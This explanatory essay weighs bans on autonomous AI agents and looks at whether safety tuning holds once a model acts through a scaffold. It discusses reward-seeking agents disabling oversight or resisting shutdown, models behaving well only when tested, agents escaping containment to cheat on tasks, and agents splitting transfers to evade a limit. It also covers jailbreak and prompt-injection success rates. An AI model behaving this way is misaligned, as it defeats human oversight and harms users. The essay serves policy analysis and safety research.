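# Banning autonomous AI agents built on safety-tuned models

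## What turns a safety-tuned model into an agent, and what would a ban cover?

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or placing orders online, without a person directing each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with an ordinary program known as a scaffold or harness. The model's developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. The scaffold passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in.

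Some researchers and lawmakers want to prohibit or limit such agents while keeping the underlying model legal. No government appears to have enacted a general ban, and existing measures are partial. A ban would also be hard to define precisely, because different people often build the model and the scaffold, and much ordinary software uses the same components.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and puts out text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Software converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or word piece in a fixed vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text. To produce each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software draws one according to those probabilities,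 appends it and repeats.

Suppose a developer pastes in auth.ts, a file that handles logins, and asks why three of its tests fail. The model replies with a few paragraphs that locate the bug and propose a fix. The reply changes nothing on the developer's machine, and the developer still has to judge the suggestion, edit the file and run the tests.

Safety tuning changes how likely a model is to produce particular outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, developers first train a model on an enormous body of data to give it broad knowledge, then train it again to refine its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they use selected examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise those that do not. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters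 that determine its output. After enough of this training, a refusal becomes the likely response to a request for malware.

A refusal is still only text, and the surrounding program has to detect it. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models returns a code for why the model stopped generating, such as a refusal, a normal finish or reaching the length limit. The bug question in the example is harmless, so the developer sees no sign of safety tuning.

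Along with the developer's request, the scaffold sends the model a list of tools, which are functions the scaffold can execute, such as running a command, reading a file or editing a file. Instead of answering, the model can then produce a structured request to use one of them. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, that such a request is only a proposal. The scaffold has to check it and then execute or reject it.

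Anthropic traces the loop using the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" as the goal. The scaffold calls the model, which outputs a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them, gets three failures, appends that result to the text and calls the model again. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the scaffold supplies them. Next, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. Finally, the model outputs a sentence reporting the fix. The loop ends here because it stops at the first output that contains no tool call.

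In this setup, the length of the run depends on what the model writes. A developer can set a firmer stop by limiting the number of passes or the money spent. A limit of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit.

The overnight version uses the same loop but starts and stops without a person. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes how to set this up. A schedule starts a run every hour, with instructions to look for new bug reports and keep working until each one has a resolution and a reply. When the model produces a final answer, a second model compares the work with the stated goal. If the work falls short, the scaffold starts another round, up to a set number of tries. An automatic permission setting lets the run continue without asking anyone, so a developer can leave for the evening and return to edited files, test results and answered bug reports.

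### Memory, sub-agents and extra computation

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Codex therefore sends the whole history of the run with every request, as Bolin explains, and the total data sent grows with the square of the run's length. If each of *n* calls adds about *k* tokens, the scaffold sends a total of roughly *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, although caching lets the provider avoid most of the repeated computation.

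A night's work can overflow the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle in one call. The scaffold then replaces older material with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. If the developer typed at six o'clock that the payments code was off limits, that instruction could be missing from the model's input by three in the morning. To avoid this, developers can keep standing rules in a file that the scaffold inserts again with every request. Another file can carry notes between sessions. Much of an agent's memory depends on managing files like these. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes file, whichever is less.

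A sub-agent is another loop that the main loop starts through a tool call. It usually begins with an empty context window, works on one piece of the job (for example, one of three candidate fixes) and returns only its final answer, so the main loop's transcript does not contain the intermediate steps. Larger set-ups can start hundreds of sub-agents.

The remaining ingredient is extra computation at run time. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in capability to this and to improved training after the initial stage. Anthropic's toolkit has an "effort" setting that controls how much the model reasons per call. Running three attempts in parallel and having another model judge them also uses more computation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability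 gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes scaffolds and run-time computation as non-model gains, meaning improvements that do not come from a better underlying model.

For the developer with the login bug, the two uses of the model compare as follows.

| | One question | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the underlying model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Safety tuning | Unchanged | Unchanged |
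| Text the model receives | A question and a file | Tool list, standing instructions and a growing record of results |
| What happens to the output | A person reads it | The scaffold acts on it |
| Computation | One reply | Many calls, some in parallel |
| What ends the work | The reply | An output without a tool call, a goal check or a limit |

Guo and colleagues write this division as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where an agent A pairs a model M with a harness H. They break H into an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for files and state, and a layer for verification and governance. That last layer contains the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code), permission gates and budget limits. The harness therefore gives the agent its ability to act and also contains most of the controls on what it does.

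The first two rows of the table need a qualification. The weights are the same in both columns, but developers increasingly train models in interactive environments to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so a current model has already been trained to act as an agent before developers add a scaffold. Identical weights also do not guarantee identical behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers to questions predict its behaviour as an agent, and treats whether this is true as an open empirical question.

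### From AutoGPT to ordinary products

Loops of this kind became widely known in the spring of 2023. On 30 March 2023, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program had the model split it into sub-tasks, rank them and work through them using web browsing and file storage. The program kept its notes outside the model. It soon topped the popularity rankings on the code-sharing site GitHub. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but it achieved nothing.

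AutoGPT wandered off task and got stuck repeating itself, and early users reported little beyond some passable market research. It matters for a ban because Richards built it without working at OpenAI, having access to GPT-4's weights, or retraining anything. His program, which anyone could copy, turned OpenAI's safety-tuned chat model into an agent.

Agents are now ordinary commercial products. Codex had more than two million weekly users by March 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which can run on a customer's own computer, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the company runs the loop for the customer. Companies also use agents for customer service and research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents, which are open source, became popular in 2026 and links them to several security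 and alignment concerns. A ban would now affect an established part of the software industry, whereas in early 2023 it would have affected hobbyists.

### Four things a ban could target

A law could make it illegal to write, share or sell scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop with tools. In the bug example, this would stop the overnight run but not the question-and-answer use. But scaffolds are small and easy to copy. Codex's scaffold is open source, and Bolin notes that users can point it at any service that accepts the same request format, not just OpenAI's models. Goemans and colleagues observe that once the method for building a scaffold is known, it spreads freely, unlike a proprietary model.

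The ban would also have to define "scaffold" narrowly. ChatGPT is a model wrapped in software that adds web access and content filters, so a broad definition would cover it. A careless definition could even outlaw the permission gates and sandboxes that restrain the agent loop, along with the loop itself.

A ban could instead target the training that produces agentic behaviour, as the best-known proposal does. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses long-term planning agents (LTPAs), especially those that plan over long horizons far more effectively than people do. It argues that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" and calls for strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The rule would apply before anyone deploys the system or connects it to a customer's files. Because it has a capability threshold,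 it would not cover every program that loops, and AutoGPT in 2023 would have fallen far below the threshold. Whether the rule covers the overnight bug-fixer depends on how well the system plans, not on whether it runs in a loop.

A law could instead allow people to build agents but prohibit deployment, meaning putting an agent to use. Researchers could still write scaffolds and study them, but a company could not run one on live work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, for the developer's own purposes, and the effect of a ban would depend largely on which of these it covered. A ban on external deployment alone would stop Anthropic from selling the overnight bug-fixer but let its own engineers keep using it.

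The narrowest ban would target a particular permission, such as spending money, running code or sending messages. Existing products already have controls for this. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, lets a developer block a named tool, or approve one family of commands in advance and require a check for the rest. A ban on spending would not affect the bug-fixing agent, but a ban on running code would leave it able to edit files without being able to test them.

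Permissions overlap, though. Anthropic describes access to the command line as access to any command that the user could run, so a rule that forbids a dedicated payment tool but allows the command line does little to prevent payments. When the scaffold refuses a tool call, it reports the refusal to the model, which typically tries another approach or states that it cannot proceed. Trying another approach is useful when fixing a bug, but it means that a ban has to cover an effect, such as making a payment, and not just one route to it.

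### Ban, cap, licence and approval

Each of these targets could be subject to a milder rule than a ban. A ban makes the target unlawful for everyone, a cap permits it up to a set quantity, and a licence permits it for people or companies that an authority has accepted subject to conditions. An approval requirement, as used here, lets the agent take a step only if a person consents to it.

Autonomy comes in degrees, so a cap suits it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes systems as more agentic the more complex their goals and environments are, and the more they plan, adapt and act directly. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) bases regulation on how autonomously an agent operates, but also endorses the argument that nobody should ever develop long-term planning agents (LTPAs).

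The effect of a cap depends on what it measures. In Anthropic's toolkit, the count of passes can reset to zero when a new message is waiting in the queue, while the spending total carries over from one message to the next. Spending can still exceed its cap, because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives, and sub-agents already at work may spend a little more before they stop. A statute that limited an agent to fifty steps would have to specify which steps count, when the count resets, and whether sub-agents' steps are included.

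Licensing would regulate whoever runs the loop rather than the loop itself. Goemans and colleagues include registration and authorisation of organisations among the stricter options for governing AI, but they concede that licences may protect established firms against newcomers and that they work poorly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the company hosting the agent had to hold the licence, the developer with the login bug might not need one. If every user needed a licence, a large share of working programmers would have to apply.

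These products used to require the user's approval by default. Anthropic still offers a manual mode in which Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in a different mode, where a classifier (an automated filter) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. That mode might satisfy a law that required approval without specifying whose. If the law required a person's consent for every edit, the overnight run would stop at its first proposed change to auth.ts, some time after six, and wait until the developer returned in the morning.

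## Why restrict the agent rather than the model?

Anyone who defends a rule that stops the overnight run at its first edit has to explain why the same model may answer questions in a chat window without any such check. Researchers have offered three justifications, which support rather different rules. The first is based on the incentives of systems that plan far ahead, the second on the control that people hand over to agents, and the third on the possibility of getting much of AI's benefit without them.

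### The danger of long-term planners

A 2024 *Science* article led by Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-written by Bengio and others, proposed prohibiting long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Cohen explained the reasoning at length on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that September. The article defines an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The central example is an agent that learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical score called reward.

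1. A sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent will be very good at maximising its reward over a long period.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so maximising reward includes preventing them from doing so.
3. If such an agent has an opportunity to take people out of the loop, it will therefore probably take it.
4. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency beforehand.
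5. Nobody knows how to build a system this capable that would decline the opportunity.
6. *Conclusion:* the law should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable LTPAs.

The second premise draws on an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Suppose an agent receives reward whenever a camera shows a tidy warehouse. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the warehouse being tidy or that it depends on the camera's image showing a tidy warehouse. An agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, and gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, would try to find out which is right, perhaps by holding a photograph in front of the lens. If the reward still arrives, controlling the camera would secure reward more reliably than tidying. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also assume that the agent does not rule out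 the second hypothesis from the start, that the experiment does not have extreme drawbacks, and that the agent has some way to take control.

Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can do better only by making interruption less likely. Cohen points out that this risk never falls to zero and that spending more energy can always reduce it further. The agent's use of resources would then have no natural limit, and Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect.

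The longer an agent's horizon, the more it gains from removing the risk of interruption. Suppose an agent collects one unit of reward per step and faces a probability *p* of permanent interruption at each step. Its expected total over *T* steps is the sum of (1 − *p*)^*t* for *t* from 1 to *T*. If *p* is 1%, the expected total is about 9.5 of a possible 10 units over ten steps, but only about 99 of a possible 1,000 over a thousand steps. Removing the risk would increase the total by about 6% over ten steps and multiply it by about ten over a thousand.

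Cohen has proposed a design, Boxed Myopic AI, that exploits this. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the person presses the button to leave. Only reward received before then counts. Nothing the agent says can affect the outside world until the episode is over, so its training gives it no reason to influence that world. Cohen thinks developers could build this, but concedes that the agent could not interact quickly with the economy.

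The fourth premise rests on a dilemma about testing. A highly capable agent could escape if a test gives it a real chance to do so, but a test with a fake chance is informative only while the agent cannot recognise the fake. Cohen imagines hundreds of papers over several years showing that tests with fake chances work, followed by an agent that can tell a test from the real world and behaves well until it is deployed.

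Evidence from current systems is mixed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models detected an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour. But people have also discovered plenty of bad behaviour in time to study it, including the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks. Neither observation settles the premise, which concerns more capable systems and would be hard to check before those systems exist.

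The fifth premise is important because Cohen does not claim that LTPAs are harmful by definition, and says some would in theory be benign, even "magnificent". Cohen proposes the ban because researchers do not yet know how to build the safe ones, and would relax it as the science improved.

### Does the argument reach a language model in a loop?

Developers use reward only during training, so the overnight bug-fixer receives none while it works. An argument about reward maximisation might therefore seem not to apply to it.

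Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots are technically reinforcement learners, since developers reward them for answers that people like, but "just not very strong ones". Most of their ability came from imitating human text. Cohen would exempt pure imitators from the ban because a system that does enormous calculations to predict what a person would write may still produce text that advances a goal only about as well as that person could. But Cohen also thought that retraining an imitator toward another objective might let it use ability that imitation leaves unused.

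Developers now do much more of that retraining. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a co-author of the *Science* article, describes the current training process in his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* After the imitation stage, models go through reinforcement learning for reasoning and tool use as well as for human approval. The finished system then acts as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this behavior, as one might say a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness. On this account, staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps toward almost any goal, so a model that is better at searching for ways to reach its goals should be more likely to find those steps.

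If Bengio is right, Cohen's exemption covers few of today's agents. But Bengio offers these as hypotheses, and they don't fully support the LTPA argument. Fixing bugs overnight is a short task with an end. We would need empirical evidence, not just the reward argument, to know whether training on many such tasks produces a system that plans over months or years and protects its ability to do so.

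A scaffold could also supply long-term planning that the model's training did not. For example, a program could ask a model for five plans, ask it to estimate each plan's chance of achieving a goal within a year, and carry out the one with the highest estimate. Even if the model only imitates people, the whole program would fit the definition of an LTPA. Its plans would probably be no better than a person's, which would keep it below the capability threshold, but that threshold is hard to set. Cohen suggests using training compute as a rough proxy, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* objects that this is insufficient for agents that reason and plan while running.

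The LTPA argument supports stopping developers from training very capable planners, but it gives little reason to prohibit running a weak model in an agent loop.

### The case against ceding control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) is by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their argument requires only that ordinary software makes mistakes, not that any system maximises reward.

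1. The more autonomous a system is, the more control its user cedes to it.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risks to people.
3. A fully autonomous agent, which can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints, could override human control altogether.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this, while semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.
5. *Conclusion:* developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

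The paper gives several mechanisms for the second premise. An agent given access to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account. An attacker could hijack an agent and make it send out confidential information, then use that information against the owner or to find new victims. Steps that look safe individually could combine into something harmful. In less autonomous systems, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a route the developers did not foresee.

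The abstract's claim that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system" rests on an ethical analysis. The authors collected statements about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. For each value, they reasoned about what happens as autonomy rises. They did not count accidents or compare systems experimentally, so the paper gives no estimate of how much risk an extra degree of autonomy adds.

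They judge that risk rises with autonomy for privacy, safety, security and flexibility, and that both benefits and risks rise for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance. Autonomy can amplify some risks, such as false statements and inconsistent answers, but these come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, so a rule about agents would not fix their source.

Whether human control reduces risk depends on what the human adds. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives examples in which human involvement may not reduce risk. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and Gwern is unsure whether a pilot supervising an autopilot makes the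 flight safer. In chess contests between human-computer teams, the human players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided who lost. These cases are evidence against treating the second premise as a general law, though they do not refute the argument about hijacked agents and bank accounts.

The fourth premise is less plausible now under one reading of "fully autonomous". The top level of the paper's five-level scale is a system that creates and executes new code, which Codex and Claude Code do every day for a large number of paying users. If those products count as fully autonomous, full autonomy has an obvious benefit. But if a sandbox or a permission gate counts as a "predefined constraint", most of them fall outside the category, and the paper's recommendation covers only agents running without such limits, which is much easier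 to defend. The paper proposes better ways to override agents and verify their limits, rather than a draft law.

### Could AI be useful without agency?

A ban sacrifices fewer benefits if another kind of system can do the same work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. They propose developing intelligence while restricting goal-directedness and affordances.

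1. Agents with superhuman abilities could cause an irreversible loss of human control. The probability is unknown and the harm extreme, so precaution is appropriate.
2. Much of what people want from advanced AI, such as medical research and forecasting, requires understanding the world and does not require pursuing goals in it.
3. A system that only explains and predicts could supply this understanding, and could also check the actions of agents that other people build.
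4. *Conclusion:* researchers and governments should favour non-agentic AI over the present race toward general-purpose agents.

The design centres on a Predictor, *Q*. Given a statement *y* and a context *x*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. This example comes from *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system.

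Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Before training, software labels most text as a record of who said what. The claim "our product is safe" enters the data as the fact that a company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. This should teach it to explain human writing, including writing that expresses ambition or deceit, without imitating it. The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. If it were rewarded for accurate forecasts after deployment, it could increase its reward by making its forecasts come true, so the design scores it only against a fixed set of data.

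A surrounding program also checks each answer before releasing it. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin and the Predictor estimates 55%. The program then compares the estimated probability of harm if it releases that number with the probability if it releases nothing. If releasing the number adds too much risk, the program withholds it.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues supplies a mathematical safety argument. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this check would still cause a specified harm with more than a set probability, and proves a bound of the form

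P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training has favoured some over others. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem does not supply values, but if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. The claim about *C* is weaker. The theorem assumes it, and the authors support it with a plausibility argument, so the safety case depends on experiments that can test it.

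### Turning a predictor into an agent

The Predictor could stay free of goals and still end up inside an agent. Gwern quotes a distinction between tools and agents by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the answer to a user, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. They differ only in this last step, which a scaffold can supply.

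The 2025 paper on Scientist AI describes how a bad actor could ask the system what to do to achieve a goal, take the suggested action, report what happened, and ask again. For the login bug, a program could ask *Q* for the probability that each of several edits will make the failing tests pass, apply the edit with the highest probability, run the tests, and add the result to the next query. This is the same loop as in the overnight run, with a different model. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the idea could come from the tool itself, because when a user asks a capable tool for the best plan, that plan may involve using the tool as an agent.

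The Predictor is non-agentic as a component, but systems built from it can be agentic. Its designers agree, and their 2026 safety argument covers hidden goals arising inside the Predictor but excludes deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top. If the argument holds, a Predictor run in a loop would pursue the goal its user wrote down and would be unlikely to have a hidden goal of its own. That is an improvement over a model with unknown goals, but it offers no protection from a user whose written goal is harmful.

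This makes Scientist AI a better argument for regulating scaffolds than the LTPA argument. Training may already have produced much of the dangerous agency in an ordinary model, but with a trustworthy Predictor that agency would come from the scaffold. A rule about the scaffold, or about who can use the Predictor without its safety check, would then address the remaining problem.

LawZero's own plan allows for some agency. It wants to put any agency the system needs into explicit code that people can audit, and to have the Predictor check proposed actions. *AI Safety (2026)* describes how this might work when a scaffold proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the deployment layer would permit the patch only if the forecasts met safety thresholds fixed in advance.

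### Progress on Scientist AI

Scientist AI has attracted funding and theoretical work faster than it has produced working systems. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In March 2026, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview, added a generator that proposes ideas under the supervision of a neutral estimator. The formal safety case followed in July. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale. Canada and Germany have jointly committed up to $300 million, according to a Chinese-language release on PR Newswire.

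Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would block risky actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. Important parts of the design are still unfinished. The July paper specifies what labelling text must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists larger agentic systems as outside the safety case and describes them as a direction of current research.

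*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective (2025)* calls the project an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability into explanation and away from open-ended agency. It may succeed, but nobody can yet show that a non-agentic system delivers most of the benefits of an agent. A legislator who banned agents in 2026 because of this argument would be relying on a substitute that does not yet exist as a product.

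### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern argues that systems confined to giving advice will lose to systems that act, for two reasons. The economic reason is Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast machine can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if human checks take up half the time of a trading decision, a faster machine can at most double the trading system's speed. As the machine improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

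Gwern's other reason is that agents can become more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also learn more efficiently by choosing its own data and experiments. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in may need far fewer patients than one whose design is fixed in advance.

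The economic prediction has held up well. Companies turned language models into agents as soon as the models were good enough, and *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that they did so because customers wanted agents. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, even if nobody asks for that.

The point about intelligence is harder to apply to a ban, because many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" happen inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. A law against unsupervised payments or cyberattacks would not affect these. Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments, so that discovery would not need reinforcement-learning agents. If they are right, tools might be at less of a disadvantage to agents than Gwern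 expects, at least in research.

Competition can also be a reason to legislate. A company that keeps people in the loop will be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Gwern accepts that legal regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view using game theory. They conclude that global coordination is the only solution, and hope it will be easier if countries can get many of the benefits from something safer. A ban in one country would leave its firms facing the same pressure from abroad.

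*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the worry that if a law holds back agents while language models keep getting better at planning, the first agents built in defiance of the law, or after its repeal, could be far more powerful than if agents had developed gradually. The post therefore considers the opposite policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools. Its argument assumes that people will build agents regardless, and would be weaker if the delay also produced better safeguards, as LawZero intends.

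### Lost benefits and defensive uses

*Agency in humans and AI (2026)*, a university working paper, describes agency as giving AI systems and their users capacities that passive systems lack, and as carrying great promise and great risk. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge some of the promise, including robots that defuse bombs and assistants that help blind people navigate busy staircases. But they argue that a semi-autonomous system can provide the same useful functions while a person stays in control.

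That reply works better for some jobs than for others. A person can easily approve a meeting invitation. Requiring approval is a bigger problem when defending a computer network, because an attacker who ignores the ban can run an agent continuously while the defender's agent waits for permission to install each patch. By Amdahl's law, the defender's disadvantage grows as the software on both sides gets faster. An exemption for defence would help, but attackers can also use software that finds security flaws, so the exemption would have to depend on who was using it.

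A guardrail of the kind LawZero plans might offer an alternative to the ban, since it could check a patch in place of a person. The 2025 paper presents this as a pragmatic option if society goes ahead with advanced agents despite the risks. A condition on deployment would replace the ban, but it would be only as effective as the guardrail, which developers have yet to demonstrate.

Supporters of the LTPA ban can reply more simply that most current products fall below its capability threshold. Cohen still expects the ban to stop some systems that would have been harmless. More research could reduce the number of such systems, but Cohen doubts that anyone will soon define the dangerous ones precisely and thinks governments cannot safely wait until someone does.

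### Why not regulate harm instead?

A government could hold people responsible for what their systems do instead of restricting how those systems are designed. Lawmakers would not have to define an agent, and a developer whose agent fixes a login bug would be unaffected. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, came close to this approach. It addressed catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage, regardless of the architecture of the system that caused them. Cohen supported the bill's approach to openly released models but said that it was not really about loss of control.

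Existing law already covers some harms caused by agents. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state did not need a general ban on agents to bring the case.

Liability can also change behaviour in advance, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. That suits many of the risks that Mitchell and colleagues describe, such as stolen data and drained bank accounts, where a court can identify a victim and order compensation. It suits the LTPA argument much less well. The suit against OpenAI came four months after the Hugging Face breach, and if a suit came that long after an irreversible loss of control, nobody could enforce a judgment. Anyone who accepts Cohen's premises therefore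 needs a rule that applies before a developer trains the system, while someone who rejects them can reasonably prefer liability and narrower limits on what agents may do.

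## Does safety training still hold when the model acts as an agent?

A special rule for agents is easier to defend if safety tuning works less well when a scaffold acts on a model's output. If a model refused the same requests in a loop with tools as in a chat window, regulating the model would deal with much of the problem, although an agent could still do more damage than a chatbot. Experiments suggest that refusals carry over only partly. Refusal rates fall by a few percentage points in some recent models and by much more in others, and a high refusal rate in chat does not reliably predict a small drop.

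### Why refusals might not carry over

Safety tuning trains a model on examples, and until recently most of them were conversations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tool calls. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. An agent's input looks much less like a conversation, and its harmful output may be a command instead of a paragraph.

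Steps that look safe one at a time can also add up to something harmful, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to avoid the limit. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000, but with a payment tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Each transfer would pass if checked on its own. The paper reports violations in up to 85% of cases in some scenarios with tools. However, the models without tools could not transfer money, so the researchers could judge only what those models wrote, and the two conditions measure different things.

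Some instructions reach an agent through its tools. An outsider may plant text in a web page or file, and the scaffold adds it to the same input as the owner's request. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, reports that models were generally worse at recognising attacks in material they encountered during a task than in the user's own request.

Long runs may cause trouble too, because the original request becomes a smaller and more distant part of the model's input as results accumulate.

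Finally, developers train models to complete tasks, which could make the models less inclined to stop. Kutasov and colleagues considered a version of this explanation and found little support for it. The improvements from their safety training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment kept improving during it. They attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training. Their evidence comes from one company's models, so it does not rule out the problem in other companies' models.

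### Early comparisons

The first tests found that safety training was much less effective when models acted as agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues found attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the model controlled a web browser, directly asking for the harmful act succeeded 74% of the time. Using a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, raised this to 100%.

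Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find out which parts of the scaffold were responsible for the vulnerability. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, and added the components of a web agent one by one. They counted a run as a clear refusal only if the model declined and the run stopped immediately.

| Set-up | Clear refusals |
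|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% |
| Goal also placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions) | 93.3% |
| Model also chooses its actions one at a time | 73.3% |
| Model also receives a record of past actions and web pages (the full agent) | 53.3% |

Each component's effect depends on the others, so the figures in the table should not be read as fixed effects. When the goal appeared only in the user's message, having the model choose its actions one at a time made no difference. When the goal was also in the system prompt, refusals fell by 20 percentage points if the model chose its actions one at a time and by 10 points if it planned them all at once. Removing a feature that rewords the user's goal before passing it on raised the full agent's clear refusals by 13.3 points, perhaps because the rewording had made some requests sound milder.

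The sample is also tiny. Each attempt is worth 3.3 points, so the first drop in the table represents two attempts out of 30.

Most of these tests used imitation websites. On real ones, clear refusals fell by a further 43.3 points, to 10%, but the agent also completed the harmful act in fewer runs (3.3%, down from 33.3%) because it could not handle complicated pages. A more capable model would not have this limitation, which prevented harm only by accident.

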